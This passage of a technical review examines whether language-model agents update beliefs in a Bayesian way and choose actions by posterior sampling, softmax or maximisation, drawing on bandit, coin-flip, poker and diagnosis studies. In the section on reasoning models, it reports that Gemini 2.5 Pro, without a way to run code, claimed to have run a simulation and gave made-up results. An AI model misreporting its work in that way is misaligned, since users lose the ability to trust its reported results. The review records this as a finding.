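Σ P(x | record) × P(hypothesis | record, x) = P(hypothesis | record),

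where x runs over the possible next observations. Each term on the left is the joint probability of the hypothesis and x, so adding them up leaves the probability of the hypothesis alone. An agent that expects to be more confident tomorrow should be more confident today.

A posterior sampler's choice probabilities also have this property. It stops the machine 40% of the time now, and after the next part it will stop it either 80% or 22.9% of the time, for an expected 40%. A maximiser's choice probabilities can violate the property. For example, when the payoff for stopping is 0.7, a maximiser stops the machine now but would run it after a good part, so its probability of stopping falls from 100% to an expected 30%. Testing choices for the martingale property can therefore distinguish a posterior sampler from an exact maximiser, although both satisfy the condition on sufficient statistics.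 Passing both tests would still prove little, because an agent that ignores the evidence and always runs the machine also passes them.

The weights in the average have to be the agent's own forecasts, so experimenters often have the model generate the future observations itself. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) instead uses only stated beliefs, regressing each change in belief on the belief before the change. The slope should be zero. A positive slope means the agent keeps moving further towards what it already believed, and a negative slope means it over-reacts. Random error in the stated beliefs would also produce a negative slope, because a belief that is too high by chance will usually be followed by a lower one. The method corrects for this using the belief from one step earlier.

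### Small networks trained to decide

Chen and colleagues turned both conditions into tests for decision-pretrained transformers, which would be exact posterior samplers if their training were ideal. They tested three kinds of network:

- DPT predicts the best action.
- DPT′ predicts the best action and the reward that goes with it.
- GDPT predicts the next action and reward in records produced by Thompson sampling, so it learns by imitation and needs no labels.

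All three were small GPT-2-style networks, with four layers and roughly 50,000 weights in their main blocks. Chen and colleagues trained them on three types of bandit. The Gaussian bandits had five options with normally distributed rewards, and the Bernoulli bandits had five options that either succeeded or failed. The linear bandits had ten options whose average rewards depended on the same two unknown numbers.

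The test of the condition on sufficient statistics used 5,000 records, each altered without changing its sufficient statistic. One alteration sorted the record from the lowest reward to the highest. Another replaced each option's rewards with their average plus random noise that summed to zero. This second change is impossible in the Bernoulli bandits, where rewards can only be 0 or 1. A posterior sampler would give exactly the same action probabilities before and after. The test checked only whether the differences averaged zero, which is a weaker requirement because errors in opposite directions can cancel. It covered records of 25 to 500 steps, collected either by the network itself ("online") or by another policy ("offline"). All 168 tests across the three networks rejected the hypothesis that the average difference was zero. The largest p-value was about 0.0002, and many were below 10⁻³⁰⁰.

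With 5,000 samples, even a trivial deviation can produce a tiny p-value. Chen and colleagues tabulate only p-values, but their test statistic equals 5,000 × d², where d is the average difference, measured in standard deviations, for the combination of actions that makes it largest. Working backwards from the p-values gives d from about 0.08 to more than 0.5. For example, sorting offline records of 50 steps from Gaussian bandits gave p ≈ 3 × 10⁻¹¹² for DPT, which corresponds to d ≈ 0.32. By the usual conventions, these are small to medium effects. Converting them into percentage points would require knowing how much the differences varied between records.

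The altered records also differed from the usual training records. In a sorted record, rewards appear to improve steadily. The replacement noise was uniform between −1 and 1, so its standard deviation was 0.58, compared with 0.3 for the noise in the training rewards. An exact Bayesian who knew the variance would ignore both differences, but training on ordinary records gave the networks little incentive to learn to do so. Some of these failures may therefore matter little in normal use.

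Chen and colleagues also rebuilt DPT and DPT′ so that the order of the record could not affect their output. Sorting therefore had no effect. But every test with replaced rewards still rejected, as did every martingale test on DPT′, so sensitivity to order was not the main problem.

Each martingale test had the network generate 5,000 continuations of one starting record, then compared its average action probabilities at the end with those at the start. The test cannot be run on DPT, which doesn't predict rewards. DPT′ failed all 80 versions and GDPT failed 78. Both of GDPT's passes came from Bernoulli bandits with online records, where it failed 13 of 15 tests. Five of those 13 failures had p-values between 0.01 and 0.05, and only eight would remain significant after a standard correction for running 15 tests. GDPT came close to having the martingale property in this setting when the starting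 record was 50 steps long, with a drift of about 0.05 standard deviations or less.

The failures of DPT′ are harder to interpret, because even an ideally trained DPT′ would fail. Suppose option A succeeds either 20% or 80% of the time, with both equally likely, and option B always succeeds 50% of the time. A therefore has a 50% chance of being the better option. DPT′ learns to predict the reward of the best action, and A is best only if its success rate is 80%, so whenever the network draws A it predicts an 80% chance of success, although the correct forecast is 50%. When these optimistic results go back into the network as ordinary data, its probability that A is best rises to an average of 68% after a draw of A and stays at 50% after a draw of B, which gives an overall average of 59%. GDPT avoids this problem because it learns from the rewards of actions that were actually taken, so its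 results are better evidence.

In the Gaussian bandits, GDPT collected almost as much reward as Thompson sampling, although its action probabilities differed. This is possible because an agent loses very little reward by confusing two options whose average rewards are nearly equal. The results are evidence that DPT training does not produce exact posterior samplers in practice, at least in models of this size. They are much weaker evidence about language models, which are many thousands of times larger and learn from text.

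### Drug trials and coin flips

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) had already applied the martingale test to language models in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* They motivate it with the example of a drug trial of 100 patients. The company has results for 50 and asks a language model to generate the other 50, many times over, to decide whether to stop early. The generated patients contain no new information, so on average they should not change the model's forecast for the next real patient. If they do, the model has in effect learned from data it made up, which they call an "introspective hallucination".

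The tests covered Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B, two sizes of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and, in some experiments, GPT-4. The prompts contained binary outcomes, normally distributed numbers, or sentences about symptoms and disease. After 50 binary outcomes, continuations of 25 outcomes mostly stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian model, with GPT-4 as the main exception. Continuations of 100 fell outside the range more often. With normally distributed numbers, every model except GPT-3.5 deviated clearly, and both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 deviated on the medical sentences. A separate test measured how quickly uncertainty shrank with more data. It shrank too slowly in Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, while Mistral and the larger GPT-3 came closer to the Bayesian rate.

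These models are long out of date, but length may still have the same effect on newer ones. Falck and colleagues point out that if a model has a small probability p of making an error at each step, the probability of at least one error in m steps is 1 − (1 − p)^m. With p at 1%, this is 22% for 25 steps and 63% for 100. Cai and colleagues obtain posterior samples by generating hundreds of outcomes in a row, so their method needs a predictor that stays accurate for much longer than these models did. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) criticises the test itself, because researchers who see only a model's samples can't easily separate its beliefs from artefacts of the sampling. The paper instead uses the model's predicted probabilities directly.

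Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, did the same and reached the more favourable conclusion that the models broadly update as Bayes' rule requires and that most of the error comes from bad priors. They read the probabilities of "heads" and "tails" from small open models, including Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2, Phi and Mistral 7B. Every model started with a bias towards heads. Telling a model the coin's bias in words helped little. Models without instruction tuning (further training to follow requests) gave heads a probability of roughly 60% to 80% whatever the prompt said. Showing a model example flips helped much more. Three flips improved the forecasts considerably, though even 100 did not remove the error completely.

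Their own measurements qualify this. In one experiment the coin landed heads 75% of the time for 50 flips and 25% of the time for the next 50. Exact Bayesian updating that assumes a fixed bias fitted the models' forecasts poorly. A rule that multiplies the weight of all earlier evidence by a factor γ at every flip fitted much better, in some cases almost perfectly. Exact updating corresponds to γ = 1, but the best-fitting values were 0.88 for Llama 3.1 8B, 0.47 for its instruction-tuned version, and between 0.31 and 0.91 across all the models.

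This discount, which Gupta and colleagues call slight, has a large effect. The total weight of the evidence can never exceed 1/(1 − γ), which is about eight flips for Llama 3.1 8B and fewer than two for the instruction-tuned version. With γ = 0.88 and a uniform prior, ten heads followed by ten tails give a forecast of 22% heads, and ten tails followed by ten heads give 78%. For a fixed coin, the correct forecast is 50% in both cases. An agent that suspected the coin might be swapped would be right to discount old flips, and in this experiment the coin was swapped. The discount is therefore compatible with Bayesian updating under some hypotheses, but not under the hypothesis that the coin stays the same.

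In *BayesBench*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) found that models' agreement with Bayes' rule depends heavily on the circumstances. They tested seven Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, giving them one piece of evidence per turn. In a coin task with 100 flips, the models' forecasts moved in the right direction but by the wrong amount. Smaller models' forecasts stayed too close to 50%, and larger models' forecasts often went too far towards 0% or 100%.

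In another task, the models saw 50 film ratings from a user who belonged to one of four types, and had to infer the user's type and predict their rating of another film. Samanta and colleagues measured the total variation distance from the exact answer, which is the largest error in the probability of any set of outcomes. For the user's type, the distance fell from about 61 points in the 3-billion-parameter models to 45 in Llama 70B. For the predicted rating, it rose from 28 points in Llama 3B to 53 in Llama 70B, and reached 66 in Qwen 32B. Some gap was unavoidable because the prompts gave only each type's average ratings, while the exact answer used more information, but this does not explain why the larger models inferred the type better and predicted the rating worse.

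*Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) measured how well changes in a model's beliefs match the strength of the evidence. According to Samanta and colleagues' summary, models were partly consistent with Bayes' rule, and larger models were more consistent.

### Models that reason before answering

In most of these experiments, the model had to give its probabilities without calculating first. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) compared models with and without reasoning and found a large difference.

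ProteinWorld is a game in which a model has to identify an unknown protein from the results of experiments. An AI invents the names and a program draws the numbers at random, so the model cannot have memorized the answers. The prompt contains the prior and all the distributions needed to calculate a posterior. The main test had eight proteins and six experiments. Five open models played without reasoning: Qwen 2.5 32B, Phi-4, two versions of Gemma 4, and Qwen 3.6 35B. None updated accurately. By the end, the probability they gave the correct protein was more than 30 percentage points below that of an exact Bayesian that chose its own experiments.

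In a smaller example with four proteins, the exact posterior after one measurement was 96.7% for one protein and 3.3% for another. Without reasoning, Gemma 4 31B gave them 64.3% and 35.7%. With reasoning, it wrote out the likelihoods, applied Bayes' rule and got the exact answer. When they could reason, the two Gemma models and Qwen 3.6 came close to the exact posterior throughout the main test. Their remaining errors were mostly arithmetic mistakes or answers cut off before the end. They also tended to spend thousands of tokens rechecking correct results.

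A harder version of the game has no formula for the posterior, so the usual solution is to estimate it by simulation. Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised this without help. It had no way to run code, but it described running a simulation anyway and reported made-up results. When Filbry and colleagues told it not to simulate, it ruled out two proteins that were still quite possible. With access to Python, it wrote a correct simulation and came close to the reference answer:

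| Protein | Reference posterior | Reasoning only | Reasoning, told not to simulate | Reasoning and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronocortin | 36.0% | 10.2% | 54.6% | 37.2% |
| Glycorectin | 21.6% | 0.8% | 45.4% | 21.4% |
| Luminase | 16.2% | 4.3% | 0% | 14.8% |
| Somatoplexin | 26.1% | 84.7% | 0% | 26.6% |

The zeros are especially harmful, because Bayes' rule can never raise a probability of zero again, however strong the later evidence.

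Filbry and colleagues also tested models on Twenty Questions, where the model guesses an animal. The model has to supply its own likelihoods, so they could only check whether its beliefs agreed with one another. With reasoning, Gemma 4 31B stayed mostly consistent for about ten questions.

Consistency between conversations was much worse. In separate chats, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave an 80% probability that Nvidia's share price would close below $150 on some day in 2026, and 90% that it would close below $140. These probabilities can't both be right, since any price below $140 is also below $150. Across 30 sets of related questions, Gemini, Gemma 4 and Qwen 2.5 contradicted themselves in more than half of the sets for nearly every type of error tested. When the related questions came in the same chat, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini and to one set in 30 for Gemma. Posterior sampling requires a single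 prior across all records, but a scaffold that starts a new conversation for each draw could be using a slightly different prior every time.

Papamarkou and colleagues cite the earlier failures, including those found by Falck and colleagues, as a reason to leave updating to the program that coordinates the models. Filbry and colleagues suggest that this may no longer be necessary. In Twenty Questions, three reasoning models did about as well by themselves as with a program that asked them only for individual likelihoods and did the rest of the calculation.

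Still, a model that can calculate a posterior on request may not do so when it has to make a decision. ProteinWorld prompts models for a posterior and gives them everything needed to calculate it. A menu of opponent strategies gives a model similar help, because each strategy fixes the probability of the opponent's next move, but an open-ended negotiation gives no such help.

### Beliefs about opponents

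Poker is a harder test because the evidence includes another player's choices. In *Miscalibrated Belief Updates in LLM Agents under Strategic Uncertainty*, Ilanyan and Jain collected 1,084 statements of belief from Llama 3.1 70B during two-player games. They compared these statements with two calculated distributions over the opponent's possible hands, one based on the cards alone and the other on the cards and the opponent's actions.

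The model's beliefs were slightly closer to the distribution that ignored the opponent's actions, by 0.014 on the Jensen–Shannon distance, which ranges from zero for identical distributions to one. It gave weak "trash" hands a probability of 17%, when the correct figure was 66%. Its updates were three to six times too large, and their size had almost no relationship to how much the opponent's action revealed, with a correlation of about 0.06. A posterior sampler with these beliefs would often act as if its opponent had a strong hand when it did not.

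*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) examined the internal states of Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and gpt-oss models as they played repeated games, a simplified form of poker, and the bluffing game The Chameleon. The models' internal beliefs drifted away from Bayesian updating as the interaction went on.

There is less evidence on stronger models, and it is less direct. *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (2026) compared the poker strategies of recent reasoning models with those of a specialist program. The best model, GPT-5.3, misread about 2% of its own hands, for example by treating cards of different suits as the same suit. The models did not appear to consider the range of hands that each player might hold. This conclusion is based on their play and written reasoning, without a comparison of their beliefs with a calculated posterior, so a model might have had better beliefs than its play suggests.

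The newest models that Filbry and colleagues compared with an exact posterior, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6, were well behind the strongest systems by October 2026. One obstacle to testing stronger systems is that companies often keep token probabilities private. Gupta and colleagues note that their method needs these probabilities, and that estimating them from repeated answers is expensive and open to distortion. Filbry and colleagues' results make it likely that frontier models can calculate simple posteriors when asked, but don't establish whether these models update as accurately when nobody asks them to.

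### How accurate the updating has to be

No finite network will satisfy Bayes' rule exactly, so a useful version of the claim has to allow some error. For a single decision, if an agent's beliefs are within a total variation distance ε of the correct posterior and it samples from them correctly, the probability of each action is also within ε of the correct value. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, its expected payoff changes by at most ε. For example, an operator who samples from a 45% belief in "faulty", when the correct probability is 40%, stops the machine 5 percentage points too often, which is close enough for most purposes.

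Samanta and colleagues measured much larger errors, of 45 to 62 points for the hidden type. The direction of the errors also matters, because a model that moves too far towards 0% or 100% will draw the same hypothesis almost every time. It will then behave much like a greedy agent, even if it samples perfectly from its beliefs. Reasoning models avoid this problem for as long as they calculate the posterior correctly.

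In a long interaction, small errors in updating can keep an agent from ever settling on the right hypothesis. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time, and the only other hypothesis is 40%. An exact Bayesian will be almost certain of the answer after a few hundred flips. An agent that discounts old evidence with γ = 0.88, as Llama 3.1 8B appeared to do, never retains enough evidence to become certain. If it samples from its beliefs, it will keep drawing the wrong hypothesis about 35% of the time, however many flips it sees. Against an opponent whose strategy was equally hard to identify, it would keep responding to the wrong strategy some of the time, however long the game lasted.

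## How models turn beliefs into choices

The posterior sampling claim is mainly about how an agent gets from its beliefs to its actions. Testing it requires finding choices that posterior sampling predicts and other rules do not.

### Four choice rules

Write P(h) for the probability that an agent gives to hypothesis h, u(a, h) for the payoff of action a if h is true, and U(a) = Σ P(h) × u(a, h) for the action's expected payoff. At least four rules could link these quantities to behaviour:

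- A maximiser takes the action with the highest U(a).
- A posterior sampler takes action a with a probability equal to the total P(h) of the hypotheses under which a is best.
- A softmax chooser takes action a with probability exp(λU(a)) / Σ exp(λU(x)), where the sum runs over all available actions x. This is the usual formula for a noisy maximiser. At λ = 0 every action is equally likely, and as λ grows the agent approaches a maximiser.
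- A biased agent takes action a with a probability that has nothing to do with its beliefs. It might favour whichever option comes first in the prompt.

Suppose two hypotheses have probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and each of two actions scores 1 if it matches the truth and 0 otherwise. The maximiser always takes the first action, and the posterior sampler takes it 70% of the time. The softmax chooser takes it with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−0.4λ)), which is 60% at λ = 1, 70% at λ = 2.12, 88% at λ = 5 and 98% at λ = 10. At λ = 2.12 it therefore matches the posterior sampler, as does an agent that picks the first-listed option 70% of the time, whatever the question.

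Even a frequency of exactly 70% therefore does not single out posterior sampling. An experimenter has to change the problem and see how the frequency moves. This table gives the percentage of the time each agent takes the first action:

| Problem | Maximiser | Posterior sampler | Softmax, λ = 2.12 | Position bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100 | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Second action pays 2 when it is right | 100 | 70 | 55 | 70 |
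| Second action pays 3 when it is right | 0 | 70 | 40 | 70 |
| All payoffs are ten times larger | 100 | 70 | almost 100 | 70 |
| Probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1 | 100 | 90 | 84 | 70 |
| Options appear in reverse order | 100 | 70 | 70 | 30 |

An experimenter can distinguish a posterior sampler from a maximiser or a softmax chooser by varying the payoffs while holding beliefs fixed, because the payoffs don't affect the sampler's choices. They don't affect the biased agent's choices either, so distinguishing it from the sampler requires varying the evidence or the order of the options.

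Adding a third action can distinguish the maximiser from the posterior sampler more clearly. If a safe action has a payoff of 0.9 under either hypothesis, the maximiser always takes it, because the alternatives have expected payoffs of 0.7 and 0.3. The posterior sampler never takes it, because under each hypothesis some other action has a payoff of 1. The test can also include an action that is worse than the same alternative under every hypothesis. Neither the maximiser nor the posterior sampler would ever choose it, but a softmax chooser or a biased agent sometimes would.

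### Choosing and mixing when the odds are known

The Cambridge Gambling Task, a standard psychology test, resembles the example with 0.7 and 0.3. The player sees ten boxes, some red and some blue, with a coin hidden at random in one of them, and bets on the colour of that box. The ratio of colours varies from 6:4 to 9:1. In *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025), Li, Zhang and colleagues gave the task to 120 people and five models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1.

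If the colours were split 6:4, a posterior sampler that drew a location for the coin would bet on the majority colour only 60% of the time. All five models chose the majority colour close to 100% of the time at every ratio. People were less consistent, especially at 6:4. The models' bet sizes were less sensible. DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini staked around 90% whatever the odds, and Gemini 1.5 Pro usually staked less than 30%.

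The result is still compatible with posterior sampling if the coin's location is treated as a chance outcome and the hypotheses concern only the odds, which the player already knows. A posterior sampler would then always bet on the majority colour too. The result does count against the simplest version of the claim, in which a model chooses each answer with the probability that it is correct. It can't distinguish an agent that maximises expected payoff from a greedy one that picks the most probable answer, because the majority colour is both the most probable and the one with the higher expected payoff.

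Posterior sampling also requires models to choose options at unequal frequencies, such as 70% and 30%, and they do this badly even when asked to. *Failure to Mix* (2025) asked models to give one of two answers with a stated probability, and the frequency of that answer was close to a step function of the stated probability. When there were three possible answers and "1" was assigned a probability of 40%, models answered "1" nearly every time as long as both other answers were assigned lower probabilities.

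*Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) found the same with recent frontier models. At unequal probabilities, they nearly always chose the same action, even when they could see their earlier choices. At 50%, seeing those choices brought five of the six models to between 49% and 55%, but they did this by switching actions in 80% to 99% of consecutive decisions, whereas independent draws would switch half the time. Giving the models an external source of random numbers fixed most of this. The three frontier models then chose the less likely action in 179, 178 and 168 of 960 decisions, compared with about 166 for exact mixing.

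A network could have well-calibrated randomness in its output without being able to randomise on request. An ideally trained DPT, for example, learns its frequencies from its training labels and needs no instruction. But it would be surprising if frontier models spontaneously matched a 70% posterior when they cannot match a 70% probability stated in the prompt. Anyone building a scaffold can easily fix this by having ordinary software make the draw after the model outputs its probabilities.

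Assuming that models sample can also lead researchers to misread the models' beliefs. In iterated learning, researchers tell a model how many heads came up in some coin tosses, ask it to estimate the result of further tosses, simulate new tosses at the estimated rate, and repeat. If each estimate is a draw from the model's posterior, the estimates eventually follow the model's prior. In one such experiment, the estimates bunched at 0% and 100% heads, which would mean, if the model was sampling, that it expects nearly every coin to land the same way every time.

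*Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* (2025) offers a simpler explanation, which is that the model may just report the proportion it was shown. If it sees five heads in ten tosses, it estimates 50%. The next ten tosses, simulated from that estimate, may contain seven heads, so the next estimate is 70%. The estimates keep changing until a run is all tails or all heads, and then they stay at 0% or 100%. Under this explanation, the estimates bunch at those two values because of the procedure, so the bunching is not evidence about the model's prior.

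### What happens when the payoffs change

*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* comes closest to varying the payoffs while holding beliefs fixed. The experimenters asked a model 16 separate questions, at temperature 1, about each of 500 cases in each of three domains. Three questions were about how likely an event was, and the other 13 called for a decision. Twelve of the decision questions specified when to act, through a probability threshold, the relative severity of the two possible errors, or a bet that gained r points if the event occurred and lost one point otherwise.

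A bet at odds of r to 1 has a positive expected payoff when the probability of the event is above 1/(r + 1). The experimenters used r = 2, 4, 9 and 19, so the thresholds were 33.3%, 20%, 10% and 5%. If a maximiser thinks an event has a 15% chance, it refuses the bet at r = 4 and accepts it at r = 9. A posterior sampler accepts both bets 15% of the time, because accepting is best if the event occurs and refusing is best if it does not. Whatever the value of r, it accepts half the time only when it thinks the event has a 50% chance.

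They inferred a single degree of belief z for each case from the model's answers and fitted the formula

logit P(act) = α + β × logit(z),

where logit(p) = log(p / (1 − p)). The fitted belief at which the model acts half the time is its actual threshold. For GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest of three models that they compared in detail, these thresholds were closest to the ones in the instructions. Qwen3 32B and Gemma 3 4B were further off and depended more on the wording. Weaker models often wanted a higher probability before acting when the prompt described the decision as a bet.

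Stronger models also switched more abruptly as z crossed the threshold, while weaker models' choices rose only loosely with z. Both trends are evidence against posterior sampling. Four of these 12 questions stated the threshold, so some of the agreement reflects models following instructions, but the model had to work out the threshold in the questions about bets and error costs. A softmax chooser with a large λ would be hard to distinguish from an exact maximiser in these tests.

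A further experiment helps explain why a model that maximises can still give different answers to the same question. Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 wrote several chains of reasoning about the same case, then gave a probability several times after each chain. Typically, about half of the variation in the probabilities came from differences between the chains. If different chains lead a model to beliefs of 15% and 25%, and it acts above 20%, its choice will vary even though it follows the threshold every time. This variation would disappear if the threshold were far from the model's usual belief, whereas a posterior sampler's choices would still vary.

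Evidence from paid tasks also fits maximisation. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* defined a rational agent as one that maximises the expected value of some increasing function of its wealth, and let the success rate it required to accept a contract depend on that wealth. The functions that best fitted the models' decisions were all increasing. This is a lenient test because the function's shape could vary.

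### The two papers that Kang cites

Kang's case against maximisation rests on two papers. Yamin and colleagues tested GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout on four diagnosis problems: heart disease, diabetes, fever in children, and crying in children. Each problem had 200 patients. The models assessed each patient five times, each time stating a probability and separately deciding whether to diagnose the condition, rule it out, or defer.

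Their "near-rational" agents choose the action probabilities q(a) that maximise

Σ q(a) × U(a) − C(q),

where C is a convex penalty. If C(q) = Σ q(a) log q(a), the result is softmax with λ = 1. Other penalties keep the agent close to a default policy or represent random shocks to its preferences. They proved that such an agent, if it reports its beliefs truthfully, must pass two tests. Once the stated probability is known, the decision should carry no further information about whether the patient has the condition. And as the stated probability rises, choices should shift towards actions that are relatively better when the condition is present.

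All 16 combinations of model and problem failed the test of information. Predicting the diagnosis from the decision as well as the stated probability reduced the squared error by about 15% on average for Llama, and by 5% to 6% for DeepSeek-R1 and both versions of GPT-5. Nine combinations clearly passed the test of direction, six were compatible with a weaker version of it, and one failed.

A truthful posterior sampler would also pass these tests, so the failures count as much against sampling from the stated belief as against maximising on it. The failures may also occur simply because the stated probability is a noisy measure of the belief behind the decision. The decision would then contain information missing from the stated probability, whether the model samples or maximises.

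The option to defer could have distinguished a posterior sampler from a maximiser. If deferring is worse than a correct diagnosis but better than a wrong one, it is a safe action that a posterior sampler would never choose, but a maximiser would choose when it was unsure enough. The two tests don't use this difference because they measure only whether choices move in a consistent direction.

The other paper, *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026), asked 20 models and 360 people to choose between gambles, using variations on three pairs. Some prompts stated the payoffs and probabilities. Others listed 20 or 100 past payoffs from each gamble and left the model to infer the probabilities. The prompts also varied in the order of the gambles, whether the gambles involved gains or losses, and whether the model had to explain its choice. Each model answered every prompt ten times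 at temperature 1.

The models fell into two groups according to how closely their choices matched those of an agent that always maximises expected payoff. Choice frequencies correlated with the agent's at 0.86 to 1 for the frontier reasoning models (GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) and at below 0.5 for frontier conversational models such as GPT-4.1. The correlation for people was 0.14, probably because the gambles selected for the study tend to make people depart from maximising. The order of the gambles and the wording of gains and losses strongly affected the conversational models but had little effect on the reasoning models. Comparisons of open models suggested that training in mathematical reasoning accounts for most of the difference.

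Kang summarises these results as noisy sampling. That description fits the conversational models but not the reasoning models, which came close to maximising, and Kang's paper is about reasoning agents. The experiment also compared the models with an agent that cares only about average payoff. A risk-averse agent could choose differently and still maximise expected utility exactly.

The conversational models' random choices are not evidence of posterior sampling either. When the prompt states every payoff and probability, there are no hypotheses left to sample, so a posterior sampler would pick the same gamble as a maximiser every time. Any variation in the models' choices in that condition is therefore noise, or bias if it depends on the order of the gambles.

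The lists of past payoffs are a fairer test because they leave some uncertainty. A posterior sampler should be more erratic after 20 outcomes than after 100, and many models came closer to maximising with the longer lists. But any agent that makes more mistakes with less evidence would show the same pattern. GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1 stayed close to maximising even with lists, while the conversational models moved much further away from it.

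To describe the choices in more detail, Ge and colleagues fitted two versions of prospect theory, a psychological model of risky choice, with softmax-style noise. One parameter, which they call decisiveness and cap at 1,000, plays the role of λ. For gains with stated probabilities, it was between 815 and 1,000 for the frontier reasoning models and between 27 and 221 for the conversational ones. With lists of past payoffs, the ranges were 147 to 1,000 and 0.01 to 11, respectively. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that these estimates are rough, but the gap between the two groups is large.

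Neither paper tests posterior sampling against softmax choice. The evidence on gambles suggests that the description as samplers fits worst for the models Kang is most interested in.

### Gathering evidence and using it

A game with explicit hypotheses allows a more direct test. *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026) uses one with four buttons. One button shows red 90% of the time, and the others show red half the time. The player presses buttons for 2 to 15 rounds and then names the biased one. Up to three buttons may be unavailable in each round. Only the final answer earns points, so the game separates gathering evidence from drawing a conclusion.

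The best possible strategy, which always presses and finally names the most probable available button, succeeds 67.8% of the time. Forty-six people who played 100 games each succeeded about 61% of the time, roughly the same as the best models. The experimenters divided each player's shortfall into two parts. The loss from inference is the gap between the player's final answers and the best answers given the evidence the player had collected. The rest came from collecting less useful evidence.

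| Player | Loss from gathering evidence | Loss from inference |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1.5 points | 5.8 points |
| Models with extended reasoning | 5.1 points | 2.9 points |

Across the eight models tested with both little and extended reasoning, extended reasoning reduced the inference loss by an average of 10.9 points, but reduced the loss from gathering evidence by only 3.0 points. With little reasoning, GPT-5 pressed buttons almost without regard to the evidence. After 15 rounds, the button GPT-5 named had an average probability of only 52% under the correct posterior. With extended reasoning, this rose to 80%.

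They also fitted a rule for the final answer. With perfect memory and no bias towards particular buttons, it reduces to

P(name button k) ∝ P(k is biased | evidence)^κ.

At κ = 1, this is posterior sampling. As κ grows, the player comes closer to always choosing the most probable button, which here also has the highest expected payoff. If two buttons have probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, raising κ from 1 to 2 increases the frequency of the first from 70% to 84%. Weak models had a κ near zero, so their answers depended little on the evidence. Extended reasoning usually raised κ, and the best models came close to always choosing the most probable button.

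The losses also seem too small for posterior sampling. If one button has a posterior probability of 70% and the other three have 10% each, a posterior sampler names the right one 0.7² + 3 × 0.1² = 52% of the time, while a maximiser is right 70% of the time. Even in the shortest games, with two presses and every button available, posterior sampling after the best presses would lose about 11 points on average. The average inference loss over games of all lengths was only 2.9 points.

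Choices in the same game also depended on more than the choice rule. Guiomar and colleagues found that some models gave too much weight to early evidence, others forgot it, and even good models kept fixed preferences for particular buttons. In one game, the evidence favoured button C until about round 11 and then button A. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss 20B switched with high reasoning effort but stayed with C at low effort. An experimenter who saw only the final answers might mistake such errors for random draws.

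### When beliefs barely move the choice

*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* looked for the link between belief and action inside the network. The experimenters trained simple linear classifiers, called probes, to read a model's belief about hidden facts, such as an opponent's strategy or card, from its internal activity. In four of five tasks, these internal beliefs were closer to the truth than the model's stated beliefs. A test that samples from a model's stated probabilities, or maximises over them, may therefore start from the wrong beliefs.

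They then changed the internal beliefs by adding a vector to the network's activity and checked whether its choices moved as they would if the new belief were true. In repeated games with two actions, choices moved in the predicted direction in about 70% of trials, against 50% by chance. For gpt-oss 20B in a simplified form of poker, the figure was close to 50%. Writing the beliefs into the prompt affected choices more but did not reliably raise payoffs.

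A weak link between beliefs and choices would be evidence against every decision rule that starts from beliefs, including maximising, posterior sampling and softmax choice. But the experiment may understate the link, because the direction a probe best reads a belief from may not be the one the network uses when it acts.

The bias towards the first option is easier to interpret. When action A, which came first in the prompt, was the best response to a model's internal belief, the model often gave it a probability above 90%. The probability of B was much lower and varied widely when B was the best response. Stating the belief in the prompt made the two cases more alike. A posterior sampler would treat A and B the same, so this difference is the kind of bias listed in the last column of the first table.

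In the paper's example game, B gives a higher payoff than A whichever move the opponent makes (9.6 against 4.2 for one move, 7.9 against 4.4 for the other). Yet in the record of play in that prompt, the player chooses A in at least two of eight rounds. No posterior sampler that was given the payoffs would do that, although one example can't show how common such choices are.

The prompts in these games required the models to reply with only a single letter. The results therefore describe snap decisions by models that strong 2026 systems surpassed long ago. They are weak evidence about a model that can work out a best response before it answers.

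### Noisy optimisation as a rival account

*Do LLM Agents Have Regret?* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2025) connects language models to a different rule, follow-the-perturbed-leader, which needs no hypotheses or posterior. The agent adds up the loss each action would have incurred in the past, adds random noise to each total, and takes the action with the lowest result.

In Park and colleagues' main experiments, a model saw the past losses of two actions and chose probabilities for the next round. They measured regret, the model's total loss minus that of the best single action in hindsight. Over 25 rounds, GPT-4's regret grew roughly as the number of rounds raised to a power between 0.35 and 0.65. Any power below 1 means average regret per round falls towards zero. For GPT-3.5, Mixtral and Llama 3, the power was usually above 0.85. The models' written explanations often mentioned summing or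 averaging past losses and then adding randomness, much as the rule prescribes. But in some simple cases GPT-4 kept accumulating regret, and the paper's mathematical link between language models and the rule depends on assumptions about pretraining data.

This account overlaps with the others. If the noise follows a Gumbel distribution, a standard distribution for extreme values, the perturbed leader chooses each action with the same probability as a softmax chooser. With normally distributed noise, it can match a posterior sampler. Suppose an agent has seen n losses for each action, knows that their standard deviation is σ, and starts with a flat prior. Its belief about each action's average loss is then normal with standard deviation σ/√n. Drawing an average loss for each action from these beliefs and picking the action with the lowest draw is equivalent to adding normal noise with standard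 deviation σ√n to each action's total loss and picking the lowest result.

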